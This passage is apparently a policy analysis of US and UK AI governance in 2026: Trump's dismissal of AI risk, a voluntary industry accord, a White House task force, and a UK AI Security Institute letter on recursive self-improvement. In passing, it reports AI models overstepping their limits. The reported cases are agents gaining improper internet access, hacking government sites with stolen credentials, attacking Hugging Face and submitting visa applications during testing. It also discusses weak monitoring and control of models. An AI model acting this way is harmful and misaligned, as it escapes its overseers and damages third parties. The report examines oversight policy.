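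### Trump calls the danger a hoax

Trump's public statements moved further from his aides' position in September. The researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction. When a reporter asked Trump on 10 September whether he had any concerns about it, he said he had none. He told another reporter, "We'll always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom."

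Three days later Trump was slightly more open to regulation. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he acknowledged a need for some, without giving specifics, and blamed unidentified "negative forces" for the warnings. By then Dario Amodei had published an essay asking the industry to slow down and the government to regulate it.

On Monday 14 September Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He wrote that the only control AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That day he also telephoned Huang, who was on stage at an event run by the podcast that Sacks co-hosted, and told the audience over a speaker that robots would not take over. Basu (2026) observed in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had made the debate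 personal.

Trump's posts were inconsistent, because he rejected guardrails while boasting that his administration had acted as one. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that he claimed credit for having stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* includes a milder reading from House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said Trump was denying only that everybody would be dead in ten years.

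Even on Johnson's reading, the group had not changed Trump's stated view, which is the second level of influence. The *Journal*'s sources said that his aides had had little luck convincing him that AI had serious downsides. On 25 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with Xi Jinping.

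Officials kept talking to the companies. On 15 September, the day after the posts, Lutnick and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, held a video meeting with Tom Brown of Anthropic about safety risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Neither official was an obvious ally of the group, since Michael had publicly rejected Coxon's warning and Lutnick wanted to counter negative talk about AI before the November elections.

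### What pulled the other way

Trump's main argument was the race with China. He thought America was ahead by perhaps a year and said his real concern was losing that lead. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones, and shares in AI companies fell. Sacks blamed America for "tying itself in knots" over safety, including by pushing for government approval of models. That is unlikely to explain K3, because the June order was only about six weeks old and developers usually need months to prepare a model of that size. The rivalry did not always weaken the group's position, since K3 also prompted officials to speed up their work on rules. Bessent, who handled AI in relations with China, also wanted to stay ahead and to keep advanced chips out of other countries' hands.

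Trump also had an economic reason to resist. People who spoke to *The New York Times*, whose report Raw Story summarised, said he feared that a pause in AI-driven growth could bring down the wider economy. His posts support this. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes him calling AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". The magazine, which is hostile to him, also notes that he disclosed buying millions of dollars' worth of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other technology companies. The shares gave him a personal stake in the boom, though any president would be reluctant to end an economic boom before an election.

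Michael Garcia, associate chief of policy at the cybersecurity agency CISA until June, is the best named source on the influence of executives' phone calls. He told Sanger and Volz that technology executives had called the president when they heard about a possible policy, and that the policy was then changed or dropped. He also described "a fear of getting ahead of the president" among officials. His account supports the anonymous ones, but he did not identify the policies in the interview, and he left too early to have seen the regulator stall from inside.

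Both opponents of regulation and people more open to it had direct access to Trump. Altman and Musk, who had both endorsed parts of Amodei's plan, remained in regular contact with him, and Altman met him at a Republican convention in Dallas in the week before the "hoax" posts. Amodei had fallen out of favour. The calls seem to have worked best for people who told Trump what he already believed. Huang, for example, told him on stage that predictions of disaster were inconsistent with America winning the race.

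Both sides gave money, which probably helps explain why they could reach the president, but not which of them he agreed with. Musk spent at least $250 million on Trump's 2024 campaign, according to The Daily Beast, Huang contributed to the new White House ballroom, and Meta made a similar pledge. But Altman had repeatedly attended fundraisers with Trump, and Altman's colleague Greg Brockman was also a very large donor, and this did not save a regulator that Altman had praised.

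White House officials also complained, with reason, that the industry contradicted itself. Musk praised Hassabis's plan in July, opposed it in August, and answered Amodei's essay in September with "Dario is right". Altman supported the essay too, but three days later he argued at a San Francisco conference that AI companies could pace themselves safely without new regulation. An aide who assured Trump that the companies wanted a particular rule could easily find a few weeks later that one of them had told Trump the opposite.

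The midterm elections gave Trump reasons both to avoid new AI policies and to adopt them. Bloomberg's reporters considered major new policies unlikely before November, and Lutnick and other Republicans disliked frightening headlines about an industry the president had championed. But a survey published by the news site Heatmap in August found that 75 per cent of the public opposed data centres in their own communities, and Trump's outside advisers warned him that he could seem out of touch. That hostility was more about data centres than rogue models, so it gave the aides a political opening but not much support for the specific checks they wanted.

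Raw Story, again summarising the *Times*, also reported that no single official coordinated AI policy and that Marco Rubio, who was both national security adviser and secretary of state, rarely took part. Under Biden, Zients, the chief of staff, and his deputy had run the work on the president's behalf. Wiles held the same post as Zients, but Trump did not want what that work had produced.

### The case for a light touch

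Sacks argued in September that existing law was largely sufficient for the time being. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product hurts someone, and other laws punish fraud. He told a *Politico* event that it was the companies' responsibility "to maintain control of their products". This approach is attractive because officials don't need to predict which models will be dangerous. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to spend money on safety, and it knows its own systems better than a regulator would.

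Liability has limits as a deterrent. It applies after the harm is done, and no payment would make up for a pandemic. A victim also has to show which system caused the damage and that the developer is at fault, which may be difficult if a foreign hacker used an altered copy of an open model. And a company cannot pay more than it has. Amodei warned that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He has a stake in the debate, and the forecast is speculative, but damage on that scale would bankrupt most developers.

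Amodei also argued that regulation would bind companies that refuse to cooperate voluntarily. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, and the fear of a lawsuit years later may not outweigh that risk. Sacks would presumably answer that the same logic applies to China, which American rules would not bind.

Sacks also warned that almost any guardrail would give more power to a few large AI companies, because they could afford lawyers and testing teams and would help write standards that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. Even Bessent shared the concern, telling the House committee, "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture, because that will stop innovation," and recommending more open models.

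Zuckerberg and Musk, who raised the same objection to Hassabis's plan, ran competitors of the three companies they expected it to benefit. That is a reason to be cautious about their motives, but it does not make them wrong. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May draft, conceded that letting officials help choose the "trusted partners" who see a model early would give the government a way to pick winners and losers. A regulator could reduce this danger by applying its rules only to the most capable models and by keeping company employees off its board. The danger also existed without a regulator, since officials were already settling the terms of releases privately with the largest companies during the summer.

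Vance distrusted the AI companies' requests for regulation. On 14 September he said he felt "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were begging the government to regulate them, and that it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* interpreted this as meaning that large firms hoped to gain an advantage over their competitors. But he also said that the administration wanted to regulate smartly. Bloomberg's sources said that before the drafting of the May order began in earnest, he was among the officials who suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies disclose information.

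Vance's suspicion does not fit well with the president's. Trump asked that same day when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Companies seeking profit would have little reason to push covertly for rules that would ruin them. Both men could be partly right only if the companies are asking for mild rules and would get severe ones.

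Sacks went further and suggested that Coxon's resignation was part of a coordinated media operation. According to PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026), he and his co-hosts called the wider alarm a "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the elections and to competition from open models. Even that article, an opinion piece sympathetic to faster development, called it unhelpful to dismiss the warnings as a hoax.

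Many of the people issuing warnings had less to gain than the companies did. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to set up international safeguards so that countries could slow automated AI research together. Coxon gave up his job. Their estimates of the danger may still be wrong, but commercial advantage is a weak explanation for their behaviour. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed that nobody should trust the industry's leaders, but wanted strict regulation for that reason.

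## From private meetings to an official task force, September to December 2026

On Sunday 27 September 2026, less than two weeks after calling the danger of AI a hoax, Donald Trump had dinner with Dario Amodei. Amodei had been out of favour, and Anthropic still disagreed with the White House about regulation and about how far AI companies may restrict the use of their products, according to Huo's National Public Radio report, *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*. OpenAI had paused training the week before, after its models gained improper access to the internet, and that week it cancelled the release of its most advanced model. The public had also recently learned that OpenAI's systems had hacked into an Australian government website and used other people's credentials to reach publicly available US census data.

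Trump did not turn against the companies, and Gold (2026), in the Semafor article *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, expected the chief executives visiting Washington that week to be "fêted" more than reprimanded. But Trump had already said in September that he would set up an "AI Force" and appoint a czar. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) connects that plan with growing calls for guardrails and with agents that had tried to hack into federal databases. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and anger about data centres was unsettling some races. Trump therefore had public reasons to create a task force, apart from anything his aides had told him in their daily meetings since June. Wiles and Bessent had wanted him to take a more active role, but it is not known whether either proposed the task force.

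### The accord of 29 September

On Tuesday 29 September, Trump launched an AI-powered government website and then had lunch at the White House with the heads of technology companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump calls the commitment the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He had decided "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and he uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems that exceed human ability.

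The accord is one page long and sets out "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). In outline, each company monitors its own models, brings in an outside auditor and has a board committee review whether it is keeping its commitments. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Duball took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

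Trump saw "a lot of commonality in the room", but the companies disagreed on the main question, which was whether to slow the development of the most advanced systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown, while Nvidia and Meta opposed one and argued against excessive regulation. Any text they would all sign was unlikely to include demanding commitments. Amodei and Altman had themselves been promoting outside evaluation firms. The weakness of such firms is that an AI company can limit what they see and can dispense with their evaluations, as the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* pointed out.

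The arrangement resembles Bessent's summer plan but has no regulator. Each company hires its own auditor and answers to its own board.

### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He led the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term and was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. At his confirmation hearing for the intelligence job, he called AI a "game changer" that was both an opportunity and a threat.

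Three officials, described in the press as vice chairs or co-chairs, lead the force with him. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive. Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources department. He previously helped build Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that manages more than $45 billion, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The force reports to Trump and Wiles and also handles the government's contacts on AI with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and the companies.

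Reporters had not named any of these four among the officials pushing for oversight over the summer. Curi groups Michael with David Sacks as wary of any rule that might slow development or reduce competition. Kupor came from the firm where Sriram Krishnan, Sacks's former White House colleague, had also worked. Bessent is not one of the leaders.

Supporters of oversight still have a place in the arrangement. Wiles receives the force's reports, and Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run its working group on the accord. Sacks has no post in the leadership, but he co-chairs PCAST, the formal advisory council, which the force has asked to study AI risk. People who fought over the May order through private calls now have assigned parts in one process. That is closer to George's "multiple advocacy", and Clayton could give each side a proper hearing. But officials expect him to bring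 "cohesion", in Curi's word, and a chairman anxious for agreement may end the argument too early.

Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority, so it cannot fine a company or stop a release. But some of its leaders have powers of their own. For example, the FTC has long treated a broken privacy promise as deception, and Ferguson could in principle take the same view of a company that publicly promised to hire a safety auditor and didn't.

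### A warning, a charter and a study

The force's leaders acted before they had formally met. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported on 13 October that this had prompted the force's first "action". The four leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. They had reason to complain, because after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of similar breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only because independent researchers had found them. But the warning came with no legal duty to report, and the force could not threaten a penalty.

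The force held its first official meeting on Thursday 15 October and adopted a charter. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Bloomberg. Earlier that month, *The Wall Street Journal* had described the force's first task as a report on AI's risks and opportunities (cited in Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

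The members did agree to commission the PCAST study. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". This agenda is wider than the June order's and includes the two subjects the aides had taken up over the summer, biological weapons and loss of control. A month after Trump ridiculed the idea of AI taking over, his own task force had decided to study control of the models. This doesn't prove the aides were responsible, because the September incidents would have made the subject hard to leave out.

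Because Sacks has argued against regulation, critics will have grounds to doubt a reassuring report from his council, PCAST. But Trump would find it harder to dismiss a warning signed by Sacks than one from Amodei. The study should also produce a fuller public record than the aides' meetings did, because the advisory committee law covers the council.

Clayton and his colleagues divided the rest of the work. Michael took on a reporting system that should warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks at the AI companies, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Kupor planned to begin by asking the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries what they needed.

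### The November and December meetings

When the task force met on 12 November, Michael talked about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, according to an administration spokesperson. Reuters summarised the spokesperson's statement in a report carried by the broadcaster CNA. The spokesperson claimed only progress, not finished standards. Michael was talking about reports from AI developers, but the members also discussed how to get reports from victims of attacks, such as banks, power companies and emergency services.

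Victims often have good reasons to keep quiet. A bank that tells the government how hackers got in may be giving evidence to its regulator and its customers' lawyers. The members therefore discussed ways to let operators of critical infrastructure disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, but made no formal recommendation. Such protection would probably produce more reports, but if it were too broad it would also shield companies that knew about a weakness and did not fix it. The protection would not cover the developer of the model used in the attack, so it need not conflict with Sacks's argument that lawsuits give AI companies a reason to be careful.

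A more urgent problem was that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was due to expire in December. The law gave businesses some legal protection when they monitored their networks and shared information about threats. If Congress let it lapse, companies would lose that protection while the task force was still discussing new kinds.

On 3 December members of the force met representatives of the companies that had signed the accord. SpaceX, which owns xAI, attended in its place. The White House then published the dates that the companies had accepted, which Reuters reported in CNA (2026):

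| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that monitor the models' alignment and keep them from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
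| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to have" an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

The four commitments vary in firmness. Hiring an auditor is a definite act that outsiders can verify. A company could announce a process on 31 December without having any working controls. For the board meeting, the companies promised only to aim for the date. The White House statement also does not specify what an auditor should do after finding a serious problem, or whether the public would hear about it.

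Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. That is fair, because the September text had left people wondering when anything would happen, and the companies had now accepted deadlines less than two months away. But on 4 December every item in the table was still a promise. By then the task force had only adopted its charter, warned the companies and commissioned a study, none of which obliged a company to change how it trains or tests a model.

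The December statement contained one reassurance, about recent discoveries by AI companies that bear on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". They may be right, but the wording does not rule out a limited or slow threat, and outsiders would need to see the technical evidence to judge the assessment.

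### Kupor's case against fixed rules

Kupor gave the fullest public defence of the force's approach in an interview with Curi. He rejected the charge that the administration was asleep, and argued that the worst response would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and base regulation on it. He said the technology would soon make such rules obsolete, and that they would have unintended effects. He suggested that federal agencies might each regulate AI in their own field, but said it was too early to know what the force would recommend.

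The attack on Hugging Face gives his argument some support, because the June order was only about six weeks old and did not cover the problem. A detailed law passed in June could have had the same gap and would have been much harder to amend. Ben Buchanan had used a similar argument to defend the Biden White House's caution in 2023, so people who dislike regulation are not the only ones who make it.

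The speed of the technology is a better argument against technical rules than against procedural ones. A legal definition of a dangerous model may be out of date within a year, but a duty to tell the government about a breakout within a few days would make as much sense for next year's models as for this year's. The accord consists largely of such standing duties, including duties to have an auditor, an internal team and a board committee. If the administration thinks these are sound enough to ask for in writing, the speed of the technology cannot be the reason for leaving them voluntary. Kupor would need a different argument against compulsion, perhaps that it would favour the largest companies or slow America down.

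He and other officials believe that outside audits and direct reports to boards have such severe consequences under securities law that they rival traditional government oversight. If an auditor tells the board in writing that a model is unsafe, directors who then tell investors that all is well could face lawsuits and an SEC investigation. This puts real pressure on companies, to some extent even those whose shares do not trade publicly. But securities law protects investors from being misled. A company could comply fully by disclosing the danger honestly and releasing the model anyway, and a hospital or water company that the model later damaged would get nothing under that law.

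Dividing the work among agencies could leave nobody responsible for overseeing the development of frontier models, as in Britain in 2023. Bank supervisors can tell banks how to use a model, but they have no authority over how OpenAI confines its agents during training.

### An informal reporting line for the testing centre

While the government was setting up an official task force on AI policy, its main testing unit, the Commerce Department's CAISI, was moving to a less official chain of command. By then the unit had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

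In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and stayed anonymous to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

The Information had published a related story on 12 October, based on people still in government. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official had said that three senior CAISI officials would move there and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. The official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leadership closer to where AI decisions were made. A senior Commerce official said that Howard Lutnick, the commerce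 secretary, had six months earlier invited the two men to manage the centre jointly with him. The two reports differ on whether staff would move to the White House or only report to it. Their sources had different interests but agreed that the White House was taking more control, so this is probably true.

CAISSI was poorly placed to resist. In April the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only days in the job. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* report. His successor left after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has also served as the centre's acting director since then. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British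 counterpart's budget.

In June Cairncross and other officials had also told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented Trump's order, according to people familiar with the matter. The centre kept testing models internally. Some officials were resentful because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the centre had still not resumed publishing them.

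OpenAI defended the centre and asked policymakers to give it more money and support, which companies rarely do for their own examiners. OpenAI may have valued the centre's expertise, but it also had a commercial reason, because security agencies might judge a model risky and delay its release if they took over the tests. The centre still had a part in the voluntary reviews, which are managed within the Commerce Department. Curi's sources say the reviews have covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and, more recently, Google.

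Critics of the new arrangement fear that political appointees could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press compares the centre with the agency that crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards from them. Buyers can trust those results partly because the agency does not clear them with people trying to help car makers beat foreign competitors. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such a role. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objected to the wider trend. He thought putting Clayton and Michael in charge presented model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

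Other people thought that moving closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This hope is reasonable, because a unit that had lost two directors in a year and had no say over its own publications was gaining little from its distance, and a warning that goes directly to Kratsios or Cairncross has a shorter route to the president than one that passes through Lutnick. But if Lutnick did invite the two men in around April, the arrangement had been developing for about half a year by the November report, and the centre still had the same budget and no permanent head. Its reports had also stopped during that period, so on the evidence so far, moving closer to Trump has taken away the centre's public voice without bringing it more resources.

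The centre could use the money, because the systems that most need testing are now agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, said there is still no standard way to do it, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. Older tests check only whether the agent booked the right flight. To find out whether it did something harmful along the way, an evaluator has to go through every step it took. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role is left for the government's testers if company auditors are now supposed to do this work. An obvious role would be to check the auditors, since a company cannot dismiss a federal agency, but CAISI can examine only what companies agree to show it.

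### What formal status changed

Unlike the aides' meetings, the task force has named leaders, a charter and a deadline, and the White House publishes an account of each meeting. If the 120 days have produced nothing by mid-February, people will know whom to ask about it, which was not true of the draft order in May.

The new White House statements report what members discussed but not who objected, so, like the Politburo readouts in China, they reveal little about who persuaded whom. Earlier accounts from anonymous officials at least described the quarrels. Even with a charter, Musk, Huang or Sacks can still telephone Trump just before he receives the recommendations.

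The task force's mandate matters more than its procedure. Trump's announcement gives it the task of ensuring "that America continues to lead the World" in super intelligence. Protecting Americans' interests comes after that, and the announcement mentions improving their lives but names no danger. Kupor told Curi that nobody in the administration disagreed with the president that "we need to win", though he also said that officials must take people's anxieties seriously and find a safe path. A task force with this mandate can do useful work on incident reporting, since reports need not slow anyone down. It would find it much harder to recommend delaying a dangerous model, because it would first have to explain to Trump why the delay did not put America's lead at risk.

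On the scale of influence, creating the task force counts as a changed decision, and officials carried it out within weeks. It did not bring the checks on models that the aides had wanted, and there is little sign that it changed Trump's mind. In late November, after midterm elections in which voters had made clear that they disliked AI, he was still trying to improve its image. He announced that the SEC would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, explained that a binding rule would probably require formal rulemaking and an analysis of its costs to companies, and could be challenged in court for compelling speech.

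## Britain, 2024 to December 2026: growth first, then a warning the prime minister repeated

Keir Starmer's Labour government took office in July 2024 on a manifesto that proposed binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month repeated the intention in vaguer terms. But Labour had also promised faster economic growth, and it gave growth priority.

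### Clifford's plan and the institute's new name

Ministers asked Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit for Rishi Sunak, to write a plan for getting more economic benefit from AI. His AI Opportunities Action Plan made 50 recommendations, including at least twenty times as much public computing power by 2030, "AI Growth Zones" where data centres could get planning permission and electricity faster, and a national library of public data. The government replied on 13 January in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), with a foreword by Starmer, who promised to take all 50 recommendations forward. Clifford then became his adviser on AI opportunities.

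Clifford's plan still included safety, and he recommended expanding AISI. But he had told MPs in 2023 that nobody could predict the next models, and he was now working mainly on data centres and public services. He delivered the safety summit Sunak asked for and then the growth plan Starmer asked for, which suggests that the leader's request shaped his work at least as much as his own worries did.

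On 14 February 2025, three days after JD Vance's speech at the Paris summit, the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) called this a "reset" and linked it to the January plan. The institute would stop working on bias, a subject it had presented at Bletchley, and concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. *The AI Security era has begun*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, interpreted the new name mostly as an attempt to please Donald Trump, but argued that the change would focus the institute more closely on catastrophic risks.

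The second point has held up fairly well. Ian Hogarth, still the institute's chair, said it would continue to take seriously the risk of losing control of very capable systems. The science secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to Parliament about the renamed institute, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. People concerned with discrimination lost out, having already complained in 2023 that ministers were neglecting them.

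That February, according to Transformer, Kyle told *The Times* that the government would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements compulsory and that he was confident Trump would not object. But ministers kept putting off the promised bill, and AISI continued to test only what companies chose to give it.

### An adviser with two posts

Clifford left Downing Street in the summer of 2025. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, succeeded him. She kept her AISI job and divided her time between AISI and Downing Street. She reported directly to the prime minister and the science secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

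Normally a worrying test result would pass from AISI's researchers to their director, then to senior civil servants, the science secretary and the prime minister's private office. Any of them could tone it down or decide it could wait. Leung could hear about it from her own staff, tell Starmer herself and explain what the test had measured.

This arrangement had a weakness, because Leung had helped to build AISI, and a prime minister also needs someone to ask whether its tests are any good and whether it deserves more money. George's system of "multiple advocacy" would have called for a second specialist with no stake in the institute. The government also asked Leung to look beyond risk and help unlock the benefits of AI. When she left, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones and securing an AI agreement with Ukraine.

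The two posts complemented each other in one respect, since Leung could draw political conclusions in private while AISI kept to measurements in public. AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described it as "not intended to make policy recommendations". AISI depends on companies for access, which gives it good reason to avoid such recommendations. The department quoted Leung under both her titles. She certainly had access to Starmer, but her influence on him is unknown because nobody has published what she told him.

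The report found that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to it for testing, and it published its results six days later, The New York Times reported. Two days after that, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that AI could now do hacking work that had once required rare skills. The dates suggest that AISI's findings reached ministers quickly, though the ministers responded with advice to companies rather than new rules for AI developers.

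Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and an adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course" (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). AISI's direct link to Downing Street had depended on her alone, and it ended two months before AISI sent its most important warning.

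### Burnham's first months

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in July 2026, partly replaced that route with more official ones. He let Narayan attend Cabinet, and the government now lists the AI Security Institute as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

In September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but added that it "could be the source of solutions", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office neither confirmed nor denied the report, but said that AISI worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. If the report was right, Anthropic had withheld the model only five months after giving AISI access to Mythos. No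 law allowed the government to demand access. The same week Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD to call for a treaty on superintelligence.

In October Ken McCallum of MI5, Blaise Metreweli of MI6 and Anne Keast-Butler of GCHQ, the heads of all three intelligence agencies, briefed the Cabinet. *The Times* reported the meeting, and the Saudi newspaper Okaz summarised its article. McCallum told ministers that AI was the most important thing for them to think about. One minister compared the moment to the start of the pandemic and the approach of the 2008 financial crisis, when governments saw warning signs and did too little.

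*The Times* added that the briefing was part of a roughly annual review of threats and that no imminent danger had prompted it. This makes McCallum's remark more telling, because he could have used a general review to put Russia or terrorism first. Ministers also had a more ordinary reason to worry, because over the summer government security testers had found 407 weaknesses in nine public bodies, including one that would have let an attacker alter the code of a major digital service.

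### AISI's letter

On Saturday 28 November, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He asked them what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace worried them and what governments should do. The four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, written by the institute's directors, is dated the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Henry de Zoete already knew Downing Street well because he had been Sunak's AI adviser there in 2023.

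Their first claim was that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, uses the term for AI research that no longer needs human intervention. A more capable model does more of the research, and the research produces a still more capable model. According to the primer, people still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

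Much of the letter's evidence came from the AI companies, and the business magazine Inc. Russia lists several of their figures in its detailed summary. In August, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI contributed substantially to more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research, but the company had not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing a new model. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

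These numbers measure how much work the companies have handed over, not how much faster they progress, since an agent can spend a day on an unnecessary experiment. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has estimated speed more directly. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post on the letter, METR thought automation had roughly doubled the rate at which models improve, but this estimate also relied on internal company data. According to the same post, OpenAI had for the first time rated a model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as "High" for ability to improve AI.

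De Zoete and Burnikell thought the danger would begin well before full automation. If AI agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, a company has to hand some of the checking to other AI systems. Any mistake those systems miss can affect how the next model develops. AI companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some, so governments learn late what the models can do. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, citing *Politico*, reported that the letter warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun.

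Second, the directors said they saw "no reliable evidence" that present safety methods "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They also knew of no method that fully ensures a model will always act as its developers intend, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*. A year earlier, AISI had sounded more encouraging, reporting that the time its testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours. The two statements are compatible because developers had become better at stopping people from misusing a chatbot, which is little help in supervising thousands of agents that write the code for its successor.

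The directors were "highly uncertain" about their main conclusion and could not say when progress might speed up or by how much, though they thought a marked acceleration was possible as early as 2027. They said progress could be slowed by shortages of computing power and new training data, or by the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. They acknowledged that many of their figures were the developers' own estimates. Those estimates could be too high or too low, since a company may exaggerate its progress to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulation.

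Each developer currently decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether it keeps to its own limits. To address this, AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering monitoring, openness about automated research, and risk management.

### What Burnham repeated

On Monday 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He read out the letter's main conclusion, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, including the words "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Leaders seldom quote an adviser so exactly, or name the adviser when they do. He also said he did not think it was "all doom".

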